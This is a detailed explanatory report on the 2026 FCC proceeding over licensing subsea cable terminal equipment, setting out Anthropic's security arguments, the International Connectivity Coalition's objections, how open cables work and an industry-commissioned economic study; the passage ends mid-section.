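# The dispute between Anthropic and the International Connectivity Coalition over subsea cable security

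## The letter, the equipment and the rulemaking behind it

Subsea cables are bundles of optical fibre on the sea floor that carry nearly all the data passing between continents. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses them. More than 90 cable systems connect the country to the world, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). At each end of a cable, submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE, or terminal equipment) turns light signals into electrical ones and back. In the first half of 2026, the AI company Anthropic and an industry group, the International Connectivity Coalition (ICC), took opposite sides before the FCC on whether anyone who owns or runs this equipment should need a government licence.

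The dispute became public through a letter that the International Connectivity Coalition (ICC) sent to the FCC on 27 May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026), a trade-press report of 29 May, says the letter claimed that Anthropic's comments on cable security contained various technical errors. It summarises the coalition's view as being that Anthropic had misunderstood both the weak points of cables and the rules that govern them. The ICC represents companies with large investments in subsea cables, including Amazon, Microsoft and Verizon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Industry Opposed to New Licensing for Subsea Cable Terminals* (2025). The Submarine Cable Coalition is a separate group in the same proceeding, and it supported the licence that the ICC opposed.

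Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed the comments on 22 January 2026. It argued that companies controlled by a foreign adversary (a government that US rules designate as one, such as China or Russia) could use terminal equipment or fibre to disrupt or intercept AI traffic, and it wanted the FCC to license the owners of such equipment. The FCC's draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), released eight days after the coalition's letter, lists three outright supporters of licensing: the Department of Homeland Security, a think tank called the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Anthropic. It gives six examples of opponents, including the coalition and, separately, Microsoft. Anthropic was the only company among the supporters, which may be why the coalition thought Anthropic's engineering arguments worth a separate rebuttal. If the FCC sided with Anthropic,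 companies that had never needed a cable licence would come under federal conditions, and some foreign-controlled ones would have to stay out or apply individually.

### From the data centre to the far shore

When a computer in an Oregon data centre sends an answer to a user in Tokyo, the answer leaves as packets, small blocks of data that each carry a destination address. A router reads the address and passes each packet to the port that leads towards Japan. The router belongs to whoever runs the network at that point, often a cloud company or a telecom carrier. An AI company that rents its computers usually doesn't own the router.

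The router passes the data to the terminal equipment, where transponders encode each stream on laser light of one exact wavelength. A single fibre carries many of these wavelengths at once. In the draft order, the FCC called this conversion the most critical function of a cable system because it turns a fibre optic cable into a communications facility. The equipment may belong to the cable's owner, one of its customers, or a company that leases it to somebody else. The FCC wanted to license the leasing company too, since it may keep the ability to access and control the equipment.

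If the terminal equipment is inland, the light first travels through land fibre to the landing station, a building near the beach. The station houses the power feed, a high-voltage supply that sends current along a metal conductor inside the cable. The power feed is easy to confuse with the terminal equipment, but it serves the whole cable and does not handle any customer's data. Normally the cable's owners, or the company that runs the station for them, control the power feed, and a customer who brings its own terminal equipment does not need to touch it.

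At sea the light travels on fibre pairs, with one fibre for each direction of traffic. A cable holds several pairs (recent designs have 16 or 24), and each can have a different owner. Builders of many recent cables have divided ownership by pair so that each owner can choose its own terminal equipment and management software, according to a handbook quoted by the FCC and written by Ciena, which makes terminal equipment.

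Glass absorbs light, so after some 60 to 100 kilometres the signal needs a boost from a repeater. A modern repeater is a sealed housing on the sea floor with an optical amplifier for each fibre. The amplifier strengthens all the wavelengths on its fibre together, without decoding the light or converting it into electrical signals. All the amplifiers in the housing draw their power from the same conductor. Repeaters are therefore shared property in a way that terminal equipment need not be. When the FCC first proposed the licence, in its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), it acknowledged that owners of terminal equipment may have no stake in a cable's common infrastructure and that some of an ordinary cable licensee's duties would fit them badly.

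The same parts follow in reverse order on the Japanese side. A different company may run the terminal equipment there than in Oregon.

Telecom companies used to own most subsea cables, usually in consortia. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, traced the change to Google's investment in the Unity consortium, whose cable entered service in 2010. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed, either investing in cables or buying large amounts of capacity before construction. Mauldin's list of cables with such owners grew from 20 entries in 2017 to more than 60 in August 2026. By 2020 these four companies accounted for two-thirds of international capacity in use, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography that the FCC cites. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the coalition, therefore both invest in cables and use them heavily. They also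 sell the cloud computing on which many AI services run.

### Running the end of someone else's cable

For a long time, a single supplier delivered both a cable and its matching terminal equipment, and the cable's owner operated both. With an "open" cable, the owner provides the fibre, the repeaters and the power, and anyone with a right to some of the fibre can attach terminal equipment from a supplier of their choice. Customers like this because terminal equipment improves much faster than cables wear out. A company can replace its equipment on shore and get more capacity from the same fibre, without waiting for the cable's other users to agree.

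How much a customer controls depends on what it buys. The simplest purchase is "lit" capacity, where the cable's owner runs the terminal equipment and the customer hands over its data at one end and collects it at the other. The alternative is dark fibre, which the owner supplies with no light in it. The customer attaches its own terminal equipment and operates that part of the cable independently. A short lease lasts one to five years. A longer contract, called an indefeasible right of use (IRU), gives exclusive use of some fibre or capacity for 10 to 20 years. The holder of a dark fibre IRU pays a sum up front and then contributes to the cable's upkeep.

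Team Telecom, the committee of federal security agencies that reviews cable applications, described such a customer in May 2025 comments that the FCC quotes at length. The customer can keep its terminal equipment in its own building, route its own US traffic and have its own staff monitor everything from its own operations centre. The committee judged that this customer, which needs no licence for the arrangement, "may have connectivity comparable to operating their own communications cable".

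Ownership can be divided further. A fibre pair carries a band of wavelengths, which its holder can split among several users, each with separate terminal equipment. This is called spectrum sharing, and each slice is a "virtual fibre pair". Users can also resell what they have bought. For example, company A might own a cable and grant an IRU for one pair to company B. B could then sell part of that pair's spectrum to C, which leases its terminal equipment from D. The FCC's licensing rules of August 2025 cover a company that controls a US landing station, and one that holds at least 5% of the cable system and uses its US end. The rules therefore cover A but can leave out B, C and D, even though those three together decide what happens to the traffic on that pair.

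The power feed has to stay near the beach, but light can pass through the landing station and continue over land fibre to terminal equipment in a data centre well inland. The FCC argued that if a cable begins and ends where light becomes an electrical signal, then in 2026 a cable may end in an inland data centre, and whoever runs the terminal equipment there is operating the cable. In the agency's view, a company that only owns the building is in a different position because it lacks the equipment owner's ability to access the traffic.

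In August 2025 the FCC admitted that it had "incomplete information" on the number and identity of such operators, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and it ordered a one-time collection of data from cable licensees. Ten months later, in the draft order to license these operators, it still expected to carry out that collection "in the near future". It therefore kept the first conditions light and planned to revise them once the data came in.

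Industry groups accept most of this description but dispute its implications. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association of internet providers and software companies, argued that a customer's terminal equipment is "an independent transmission facility". It argued that a customer's control over its own capacity gives it no control over the rest of the cable, and that the presence or absence of one customer's equipment cannot disable the cable. INCOMPAS added that arrangements for terminal equipment vary widely, which is a reason to be wary of general statements from either side.

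The two descriptions are compatible, because Team Telecom was describing a company's power over its own fibre and INCOMPAS was describing the limits on its power over fibre that belongs to others. A company may be unable to harm the other fibre owners on a cable and still have a great deal of power over everyone who has bought capacity from it. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the coalition depends on whether a given claim is about the company's own fibre or other people's.

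### Who decides

The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio in the United States. Its power over subsea cables comes from the Cable Landing License Act of 1921, which requires a licence to land or operate a cable connecting to the United States. Congress gave the licensing power to the President, and an executive order of 1954 passed it to the FCC. The agency still needs the State Department's approval before it grants or revokes a licence. One point in dispute is whether a company that runs only terminal equipment "operates" a cable under the Act.

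Team Telecom's full name is the Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States Telecommunications Services Sector. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other standing members. It advises the FCC, which decides whether to grant a licence. The FCC said in 2025 that it generally sends the committee any cable application in which a foreign owner holds 10% or more of the applicant. The committee looks for risks to national security and law enforcement, and it often asks the applicant to sign an agreement that limits those risks, for instance by restricting who may enter a landing station. It can also review licences that the FCC has already granted. A company that needs no licence files no application, so the committee does not review it.

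Executive branch agencies differed on the licensing of terminal equipment. Homeland Security, one of the committee's members, told the FCC in January 2026 that a blanket licence, which the FCC grants by rule to a whole class of companies without individual applications, was a good step and would add no significant burden for large operators. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the White House on telecom policy, had doubts, as did companies that would have to hold the licence. In May 2025, NTIA (2025) had backed the FCC's efforts in general and urged close coordination with the security agencies. By early 2026 it was warning of harm to the market and asking for limits, such as an exemption for existing equipment or for trusted vendors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA not Sold on New Licensing for Subsea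 Cable Terminals* (2026).

### The proceeding up to June 2026

The FCC makes rules by publishing a proposal, collecting a round of comments and then a round of replies, and eventually voting on an order. In this proceeding it also accepted ex parte filings, which are letters or records of meetings submitted outside those rounds, provided they went on the public docket. Anthropic submitted its ex parte filing almost four weeks after the last comment deadline, and the coalition's letter came four months after that.

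- 22 November 2024: The FCC opened its first major review of the cable rules since 2001. Among much else it asked whether companies that own or control terminal equipment should have to hold a cable licence. Many commenters, the coalition included, said no in the spring of 2025, while Team Telecom pointed to substantial security risks.

- 7 August 2025: The agency adopted a first order, which it released on 13 August. According to the full text, also published as the FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), it declined for the time being to license owners of terminal equipment, though it did bar cable licensees from new deals that would let companies under a foreign adversary's control install such equipment. In the same document it proposed the blanket licence. It also asked about artificial intelligence, but with AI inside the cable system in mind,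 as a tool for routing traffic and predicting faults. Anthropic would write about cables as carriers of AI traffic, a different subject.

- 26 November and 26 December 2025: Comments and then reply comments on the proposal fell due. Industry groups remained largely opposed, and the coalition argued that the August order already dealt with the risk.

- 22 January 2026: Anthropic sent its letter to the FCC. A machine-written summary of the dispute dates this filing to 27 May, which is wrong. The FCC cites it as filed on 22 January, and 27 May is the date of the coalition's letter attacking it.

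- 27 May 2026: The coalition wrote to the FCC about Anthropic's errors.

- 3 and 4 June 2026: The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced new rules, with faster approval for trusted cable operators as the main selling point of the FCC's *Chairman Carr Proposes to Accelerate the Buildout of Secure Submarine Cable Infrastructure* (2026). The draft order followed a day later and included the blanket licence. The coalition's letter had not kept Anthropic out of it. The FCC cited Anthropic's filing in its first paragraph, on the need to rethink the security of cables, and drew on it again for a list of threats. The text was still only a draft, open to change, and companies could go on lobbying until about a week before the vote.

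- 25 June 2026: The commissioners adopted the new rules, as the FCC (2026) announced the same day. The final text came out on 30 June, the release date that the FCC (2026) gives in a later notice.

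## Anthropic's case for licensing terminal equipment

The attacker in Anthropic's January letter is a foreign-controlled company that owns or operates terminal equipment or fibre on the cable. It doesn't have to cut a cable or break into a network, because other people's traffic already passes through its equipment or fibre. The quotations below are from pages 3, 4 and 9 of the letter, as quoted in the FCC's draft order.

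Anthropic identified the governments it meant by citing a Commerce Department list that includes China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Under the FCC's test, a 10% stake in a company's votes or equity is enough for it to count as controlled by one of them. A hostile owner might therefore look like any other private firm. Team Telecom told the FCC that, in its experience, foreign adversaries "use a host of seemingly innocuous corporate entities" to pursue their aims.

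### Four ways to misuse a place on the cable

The FCC sorts Anthropic's claims into physical disruption, manipulation of service, interception and active attacks.

Physical disruption is the bluntest form of attack, although it need not damage anything. Anthropic wrote that hostile owners of terminal equipment or fibre could "selectively deny service, degrade performance, or power down infrastructure supporting AI workloads". (A workload is a computing job, such as answering users' questions or training a model.) An attacker that runs the terminal equipment can switch off the transponder for one customer's wavelength and leave the neighbouring wavelengths on. An attacker that has leased out its equipment may be able to do the same if, as the FCC argues, it keeps some control. An attacker that owns only a fibre pair can disconnect it, which cuts off everybody who uses it. The victim's traffic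 then stops until it is rerouted.

A ship's anchor can disable a whole cable, and everyone who uses it soon notices. An operator can switch off a channel to cut off only one company's traffic, on a day the operator chooses, and call the outage a fault.

Anthropic also worried that an attacker could degrade a channel without shutting it down. It wrote that a hostile operator could push performance "below workload requirements without complete service denial" by changing priorities, throttling or rerouting. The operator might lower a channel's data rate, hold one customer's packets behind those of others, or send them by a longer route. Some of these steps happen in a router rather than a transponder, so an attacker that controls both has more options than one that controls only the terminal equipment. As a result, an AI service might respond slowly, or a transfer between data centres might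 not finish in time. Such sabotage is harder to prove than an outage because congestion and ageing equipment can cause the same symptoms.

The claim about interception depends on where data is encrypted and decrypted. Encryption scrambles data so that only somebody with the key can read it. In link-layer encryption, which Anthropic described as common between data centres, the terminal equipment at one end of the cable encrypts everything it sends, and the equipment at the other end decrypts it. A spy who taps the fibre in between cannot read the data. But the data enters and leaves the equipment without that layer of protection, and the keys may be stored in the equipment or in the software that manages it. Anthropic concluded that whoever owns or runs the equipment may be able to get the keys or the decrypted traffic even on an encrypted link. If traffic has no encryption at all, the equipment's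 owner can read it directly, and the fibre's owner can tap it, which Anthropic called "passive interception".

In the passages the FCC quotes, Anthropic makes this claim only about unencrypted traffic and traffic encrypted on the link. It doesn't claim there that the equipment's owner could break encryption that a sender's computer applied before the data reached the cable.

Anthropic was vaguest about active attacks, in which an attacker alters, delays, drops or inserts traffic instead of only copying it. Anthropic wrote that operational control of the equipment by companies from the listed countries "may create opportunities for active attacks that encryption alone cannot fully mitigate". The FCC quotes no example. The attacker might interfere while two computers agree on their keys, or delete packets that it can't read but can recognise by their addresses. It would have to run the equipment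 or be able to take control of it, and owning only the fibre would give it much less opportunity to interfere. The harm could range from failed connections to corrupted data. Without a worked example, it is hard to say how much this adds to the other three threats.

### Why an AI company would write to the FCC

Several contracts often separate an AI developer from the companies that could harm it in this way. In the earlier example, D leased terminal equipment to C, which had bought spectrum on another company's fibre pair. Suppose that a foreign adversary controls D, a cloud company buys capacity from C, and an AI developer rents computers from the cloud company. The developer's traffic then depends on D, but the developer has no contract with D and has probably never heard of it. The developer can ask the cloud company for assurances, but the cloud company may not know who D is either.

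The FCC still lacked data on such operators, and it warned in the draft order that adversary-controlled ones could go undetected for a considerable time. A customer can only ask its own supplier who runs the equipment, whereas a regulator with authority over the equipment's owners can require all of them to answer. That is probably the best reason for an AI company to take the problem to the FCC instead of handling it by contract.

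Anthropic referred to "critical AI workloads", but the FCC quotes no definition of the term. Anthropic's remark about encryption between data centres suggests that it meant more than chatbot conversations. AI companies also copy models and data between data centres. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are among a developer's most valuable secrets, because a thief who has them can run the model. Users' questions can also contain confidential documents. Anthropic grouped such concerns under "workload confidentiality", and it called the places that house terminal equipment "the locus of greatest vulnerability to workloads that traverse cables".

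The FCC gives some reasons to agree with that last claim. Terminal equipment is on land, where people can reach it, unlike the fibre and repeaters on the sea floor. It also increasingly shares buildings with data centres that hold sensitive data. Zelie Petit of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom the FCC quotes, said landing stations are often nondescript buildings with little physical security. But Petit's point is mostly about outsiders who might get in, so it supports better locks and guards at least as much as a rule about who may own the equipment.

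More traffic is also at stake than before. International bandwidth reached 1,835 terabits per second in 2025 after growing by about 24% a year for four years, according to TeleGeography figures cited by the FCC. The FCC also points to new cables that Google and Amazon have announced since August 2025 and links the wave of investment to AI. This is good evidence that AI companies increasingly depend on subsea cables, but it does not show how many of the companies at the cables' ends are hostile.

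Nothing in the draft order suggests that Anthropic owns terminal equipment, so other companies would bear most of the cost of licensing. This helps to explain why Anthropic could support a rule that Microsoft and the members of the coalition opposed, though it doesn't make Anthropic's engineering wrong.

### What Anthropic wanted the FCC to do

Anthropic backed the blanket licence that the FCC had proposed in August 2025. Companies under a foreign adversary's control would not receive it, and those that already had equipment in place would have to file a yearly report.

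Most of the protection would come from keeping those companies out, because a licensed operator would still have the technical means to throttle a customer. Anthropic argued that restricting ownership would deny foreign adversaries the opportunity to do so. It wrote that this "would address availability risks", meaning denial and slowing of service, and would "substantially reduce risks to workload confidentiality". The second claim is rightly more modest, because Anthropic had itself warned that the owner of fibre can tap unencrypted traffic, and a licence for terminal equipment does not cover a company that holds fibre and leaves the equipment to somebody else. The 5% threshold in the August 2025 rules covers some of these companies, but the owner of one pair on a 24-pair cable has only about 4% of the fibre and could fall below it.

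Besides licensing, Anthropic proposed additional requirements for licensed owners of terminal equipment on page 9 of its letter, to address the risk that a foreign adversary owns or controls their third-party service providers. The FCC mentions these requirements without listing them. An American company might own its terminal equipment but hire an outside firm to log in remotely to monitor it, update its software and fix faults. If that firm answers to a foreign adversary, it may be able to do most of what a hostile owner could do, and a check on the owner's shareholders would miss it. This seems a stronger point than the general warning about active attacks, since the attacker needs only a service contract and a password.

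### The security agencies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies

Homeland Security wrote to the FCC on 7 January 2026, two weeks before Anthropic did. It argued that owners of terminal equipment, however small their interest in the cable, are "fundamentally involved in the operation of the cable" and "can install equipment that may ...". Anthropic wrote mainly about traffic that a hostile company handles itself, while Homeland Security's wording is broad enough to cover harm to the rest of the cable, which industry groups say a customer's equipment cannot cause. The wording also helped the FCC on the disputed legal question of whether such owners operate a cable.

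Homeland Security offered less technical detail than Anthropic. Its published quotations contain nothing about AI, throttling or encryption, and they don't explain how the equipment would affect the cable. Broadband Breakfast reported that the department asked to be able to review, on request, anything that existing owners of terminal equipment tell the FCC. The department also supported an FCC plan to share that information without consulting the companies first. It seems to have valued the licence partly as a way to learn who the owners are.

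Team Telecom had already made much of this argument before Anthropic joined the dispute. NTIA submitted the committee's case to the FCC in May 2025 in *Reply Comments of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2025), filed on behalf of several executive branch agencies. The committee warned that buyers of dark fibre who attach their own equipment could include telecom companies under a foreign adversary's control, and even governments, and that such buyers might keep their access for the "entire life of the cable". In a separate letter to the FCC, the committee said that an adversary could use this access to intercept or misroute Americans' communications, and called this "a serious counterintelligence risk".

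Anthropic and Team Telecom both mentioned changes of route. Anthropic was concerned that a detour would make a service too slow, while Team Telecom was concerned that it would take the data somewhere a foreign intelligence service could collect it. The FCC quotes nothing from Team Telecom about denying service to AI companies, but Team Telecom's argument covers everybody's communications, so it doesn't depend on AI traffic being special.

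In November 2022 the committee advised the FCC to reject an extension of the ARCOS-1 cable that would have linked the United States to Cuba. A Cuban state-owned company was to be an IRU customer on the new segment, and the committee thought the arrangement would serve the Cuban government's intelligence aims. The case shows that US security officials took the risk from a mere customer seriously years before Anthropic's letter. It is a weaker precedent for the licence itself, because the committee could examine the Cuban company as a result of the cable's owners needing the FCC's permission for the extension. A resale of fibre on an existing cable might never have come before the committee, and supporters of the licence wanted to close that gap.

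The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) had filed its comments on 20 November 2025 and asked for the toughest rules of the group. It wanted every owner and operator of terminal equipment to hold a licence, so that anyone with a significant stake in building, running or maintaining a cable would come under the FCC's authority. It also wanted to bar companies under a foreign adversary's control from having "any current or new" terminal equipment on cables to the United States, whereas the FCC's proposal let those with existing equipment file reports. Finally, FDD (2025) wanted all licensees to file a yearly report on foreign adversaries, even if they had no ties to them. The report would state who owns and operates the terminal equipment, where it is, and whether they sell, share or swap fibre or spectrum.

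FDD also had wider aims than Anthropic. It asked for security standards that would cover natural disasters as well as hostile states, and wanted the economy to keep running in a crisis. It also wanted to deter countries, including China, from reaching or damaging cables by physical or cyber means. But FDD argued mainly about who should answer to the FCC, and gave no account comparable to Anthropic's of what an owner could do to the traffic.

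In the passages that the FCC quotes, none of these supporters names an attack through terminal equipment on a cable to the United States. They argue from what the equipment makes possible and from what the agencies say they know about foreign adversaries' methods. Outsiders have little way to check the intelligence, though they can test the engineering claims. The Telecommunications Industry Association, which opposed the licence, told the FCC that it was "not in a position to refute" Team Telecom's concerns about equipment run by foreign governments, though it thought the FCC already had the tools to deal with them. Even NTIA, which had doubts about cost in February 2026, recognised that licensing the owners would bring security benefits.

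Anthropic's letter came before the coalition's, so it could not have been a reply to it. General searches on the dispute turned up no later reply from Anthropic, though the FCC's docket may contain one.

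## The coalition's case against Anthropic's claims

The coalition's members know terminal equipment from experience, and some of them could also come under the rules that Anthropic wanted.

### Who the members are and what they own

Broadband Breakfast named Amazon, Microsoft and Verizon only as examples of members, so the full membership is unclear. Ciena and the research firm TeleGeography hosted a webinar about the coalition's work, with speakers from Meta and Amazon Web Services. Meta and Ciena therefore seem sympathetic to the coalition, but taking part in a webinar doesn't make them members. Ciena's invitation described a campaign for helpful policies and against "overly restrictive regulations that could stifle innovation". Ciena sells terminal equipment, so it benefits when cable customers are free to buy their own.

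Mauldin notes that the big cloud companies own some cables and have acquired full or partial fibre pairs, leases and IRUs on others. For example, Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish-owned carrier Telxius first funded and owned the transatlantic cable MAREA, and each could operate its part independently, according to Analysys Mason's *Submarine cables are fundamental to maintaining US tech leadership* (2026), a study that the coalition commissioned. AWS later acquired one fibre pair through an IRU. The FCC proposed to license customers in that position if they attached their own terminal equipment and held no licence for the cable.

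The coalition's members have a stake in the outcome because they would bear some of the cost of licensing and want faster approval for new cables. But they also have good reasons to want hostile companies kept away from systems they own and use. The coalition praised the August 2025 order for largely shutting foreign adversaries out, and it did not defend hostile ownership. It disagrees with Anthropic about how much further regulation should go and who should carry the burden.

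Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it would get the protection while other companies did most of the paperwork. But neither the AI industry nor the cable industry was united on the licence. INCOMPAS (2025), which opposed it, describes itself as an association for competitive communications and "AI infrastructure". The separate Submarine Cable Coalition told the FCC that a blanket licence "threads the needle" between no licensing at all and making every equipment owner a co-licensee of the cable. That support makes it hard to dismiss licensing as an idea that appeals only to those outside the cable business.

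### The letter of 27 May

Searches did not turn up the coalition's letter. The only press account they found was Broadband Breakfast's report, and its opening gives no example of an alleged error. The coalition's corrections therefore cannot be compared with Anthropic's sentences one by one.

According to the machine-written summary that misdated Anthropic's filing, the coalition argues in its letter that throttling AI traffic through terminal equipment is implausible and that Anthropic's proposals are redundant. No other source confirms that either point is in the letter. Both fit the coalition's earlier comments, so the summary could be accurate or could be a guess based on them.

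If the letter's arguments were similar to those in the comments, the complaint that Anthropic had misunderstood the weak points of cables was probably about how little one customer's equipment can affect the rest of a cable. The complaint about regulations was probably about what the August 2025 order already prohibits. This is an inference, and the letter may have contained better arguments.

The FCC's response doesn't help much in judging the letter either. In the paragraphs of the draft order that defend its authority and grant the blanket licence, the FCC answers the coalition's earlier comments but never mentions the letter. However, the coalition wrote the letter only eight days before the draft came out, which left the staff little time to rework a long document. The coalition also made its case in an ex parte presentation to Chairman Carr's office and the agency's International Bureau,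 according to an FCC list of such presentations.

### The argument from separation

The coalition's main engineering argument, on page 23 of its comments on the 2025 proposal, is that third-party terminal equipment (equipment not owned by the cable's operator) is "physically and logically separated from the cable system". The coalition wrote that such equipment "can only affect their own traffic that flows over the fiber pair".

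Physical separation means that the customer's machines stand in their own racks, or in another building, and connect only to the fibre the customer has bought, not to the power feed or anyone else's fibre pair. Logical separation means that the customer's engineers control their own transponders through their own management system and have no login for the cable operator's system or another customer's.

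Suppose a cable has 16 fibre pairs and a customer with its own equipment uses one of them. If the customer switches everything off, its pair stops carrying traffic and the other 15 keep working. Microsoft made the same point in comments to the FCC, which INCOMPAS quotes, saying that the cable "would continue to operate even without third party SLTE". Microsoft concluded that holders of IRUs "cannot harm other capacity holders or the submarine cable system itself".

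This is a good answer to Homeland Security's broad warning about what equipment owners might do to a cable. It is most convincing when the customer has a whole fibre pair, and less convincing when several users share the spectrum on one pair and the same amplifiers boost all their light.

The coalition's argument is much weaker against Anthropic because of the words "their own traffic". Under that wording, data from a capacity reseller's customers counts as the reseller's own traffic, and Anthropic was worried about those customers. Microsoft's test has the same gap, since the cable may keep working while everyone who bought capacity from the missing customer is cut off.

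Separation alone doesn't answer this. The coalition might have been able to answer it in May by arguing, for instance, that a large AI company spreads its traffic over several cables, or that customers would notice throttling and leave.

Several other groups made the same argument. The North American Submarine Cable Association (NASCA), a trade group, told the FCC that owning and operating terminal equipment is "not the equivalent of ownership and operation of the submarine cable itself". The Telecommunications Industry Association said the equipment's owners are often independent companies, many of which have no stake in the cable and no control over its operation.

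The agreement among these filings adds less support than their number suggests, because they share wording and are not independent engineering opinions. Microsoft used almost the same phrase as NASCA. INCOMPAS took its key sentence about harm to other users from the comments of Microsoft, a coalition member, and repeated nearly verbatim the coalition's complaint about a burden "without any corresponding efficiencies or national security benefit". Trade groups with overlapping interests often coordinate, and there is nothing improper in that. The claim about separate fibre pairs is believable mainly because it fits the way open cables work.

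INCOMPAS used separation to make a more defensible practical argument that a customer controlling only its own equipment can't reasonably vouch for everybody else's. It therefore objected to making equipment owners certify whether "their submarine cable systems" contain anything on the FCC's Covered List of equipment and services that the US government considers an unacceptable security risk. It wanted such certifications to cover only what the owner controls.

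It also compared terminal equipment with the equipment that ordinary telephone and internet customers keep on their premises, which the FCC lets them operate without a licence. The comparison suits a business that uses a wavelength for its own offices, but not a company that sells international capacity to others, because very few ordinary customers use their equipment to sell telecom services.

### Delay, cost and the offer of notification

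The coalition told the FCC that licensing would delay the deployment and operation of cables and disrupt commercial arrangements. The FCC replied that a company under a blanket licence would not have to file an initial application. This removes most of the concern about waiting for permission, at least for companies with no tie to a foreign adversary. The remaining burden is mostly ongoing work, such as reporting capacity every year and keeping security plans up to date.

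INCOMPAS said that many cable owners hold IRUs on other companies' cables as a backup, so they might take on new licensing duties merely to keep their networks reliable. Some capacity holders are telephone and data carriers that already need a separate FCC authorisation for international service, while others are ordinary businesses that use the capacity only for their own operations. INCOMPAS thought that licensing them all would divert attention from "the relatively small subset of arrangements" that could plausibly threaten security.

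That last criticism has some merit. A manufacturer that connects its own factories has nobody else's traffic to throttle, yet the FCC proposed to license it on the same terms as a reseller. But neither the FCC nor INCOMPAS could say how small the risky subset was, because the FCC hadn't yet collected the data. The objections that the FCC quotes include no cost estimate for the extra work. Homeland Security, which expected little extra burden for large operators, gave no figure either.

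If the FCC insisted on more oversight, the coalition, Microsoft, INCOMPAS and NASCA were all willing to accept some form of notification instead of a licence. INCOMPAS explained that each owner or operator would file a notice identifying its arrangements and giving basic facts about its ownership and operations. The FCC could then watch for changes and ask questions. Microsoft said this would acknowledge the FCC's oversight "without requiring the Commission's affirmative and prior consent".

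This offer narrows the dispute considerably. The FCC would learn from a notice who runs the equipment, which an AI company may be unable to find out for itself, but a notice would not stop a hostile owner from starting operations. Microsoft answered that the FCC could "address problems later through new regulation or enforcement inquiry". Acting later may be soon enough for throttling, since the damage ends when somebody removes the operator, but it is too late for data that has already been stolen.

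The FCC rejected notification, saying it would be impractical to enforce without a licence. It also argued that a blanket licence with few reporting duties would be less burdensome than a notice from every owner, but the coalition's members, who would have had to do the paperwork, evidently disagreed.

### The study of licensing delays

Analysys Mason, a telecoms consultancy, finished its study for the coalition on 27 April 2026, exactly a month before the letter. Some coalition members sponsored it and some contributed interviews and guidance, but the consultancy took sole responsibility for the analysis. Its staff did the research in the last quarter of 2025, combining public statistics with confidential interviews of cable owners, investors, suppliers, and lawyers who handle licence applications.

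Everyone Analysys Mason interviewed complained about complexity, open-ended timetables and security terms that officials negotiate from scratch for each cable. Team Telecom officially has 120 days for its first review and 90 more if standard measures can't deal with the risks. But the 120 days begin only when the committee considers the applicant's answers complete, and it can keep asking questions. According to Analysys Mason, the time needed to deploy a new cable rose from about three years to more than five. One American cloud company blamed permitting for nearly all of the increase. A law firm said that the FCC's initial processing of applications used to take about three weeks and could now take six months.

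Confidentiality may well have made the interviewees franker, but it also leaves readers unable to tell which complaints came from the coalition's own members or to check them against particular applications. The interviewees had an interest in shorter reviews, except for some of the lawyers, who, Analysys Mason noted, arguably profit from long ones. The study contains no comparable interviews with the officials who conduct the reviews.

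The consultancy also estimated that abandoned projects had cost between $500 million and $1 billion. It counted three Pacific systems whose owners gave up all or part of the cable after the government refused permission. One unnamed investor described an unused cable that had cost at least $300 million in total, with 80% of its length already on the sea floor. At least two of the three systems, the Hong Kong-America cable and the Pacific Light Cable Network, were meant to land in Hong Kong. These large losses came from late refusals, so they show why companies want an early answer, but they show little about what delay costs on a route that the government is willing to approve.

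The study's biggest number is a possible loss to the US economy of $151 billion to $301 billion over the years 2031 to 2035, in 2025 prices. Analysys Mason got there in three steps:

- It began with the US government's last estimate of the digital economy, $2.6 trillion in 2022, or about 10% of GDP. Extending past trends took this to $5.2 trillion in 2035.
- It then assumed that delays to cables would help to erode American leadership in technology, and that the digital economy would add 5% or 10% less in new growth after 2030 than the trend implied. GDP in 2035 would then be $62 billion or $124 billion lower.
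- Finally, it added up the losses for the five years and took out inflation at 2% a year.

The figures imply that the digital economy would grow by about $1.24 trillion between 2030 and 2035, and the $62 billion loss is 5% of that growth, the slowdown assumed in the second step. Doubling the assumed slowdown would double the loss. Analysys Mason did not estimate how much cable delays would slow growth, and it called the calculation illustrative. It also acknowledged that delays had not so far prevented American companies from competing effectively abroad. The $62 billion is best read as the loss if growth slowed by 5% for any reason.

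None of these figures measures the cost of what Anthropic proposed. The study covers licences to land new cables and their security reviews, not a blanket licence for terminal equipment, which would involve no such review for most companies. The study supports the coalition's wider campaign much better. Analysys Mason's recommendations include standard security terms and a "frequent flier" programme for known American companies that want to build cables to friendly countries. Anthropic's supporters could accept both and still want the owners of terminal equipment to hold a licence.

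The study is more relevant to the argument over where cables are vulnerable. According to figures Analysys Mason cited, human activity, chiefly fishing and anchors, causes more than 85% of disruptions, and natural events cause nearly all the rest. It described deliberate sabotage as possible but historically very rare. As a remedy, it favoured more cables on more varied routes, which is one reason the industry regards slow licensing as a security problem in its own right.

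This is a reasonable account of how cables break, but the statistics count only physical damage. If an operator slowed one customer's traffic from a control room, the cable would be intact and the attack would not appear in the statistics. Extra routes would help the victim if the victim noticed the attack and a different company controlled the alternative route. They would not help a customer whose data someone had already copied.

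## Can terminal equipment be used to slow or cut off AI traffic?

The coalition wrote that outside companies' terminal equipment can affect only "their own traffic", while Anthropic assumed that a hostile operator would be carrying someone else's traffic. Both arrangements exist, and the equipment can look the same in both.

### Whose traffic passes through the equipment

A manufacturer that buys a whole fibre pair just to connect its own factories can cut off only itself, so Anthropic's warning about denied service doesn't apply, even if a foreign adversary owns the manufacturer. In *Technology for Minimum Compromise*, a trade-magazine article on designing shared cables, Frisch also writes that activity on one fibre pair does not affect another. Because Frisch was writing about design, not regulation, the article supports the coalition better than another filing with the same wording would.

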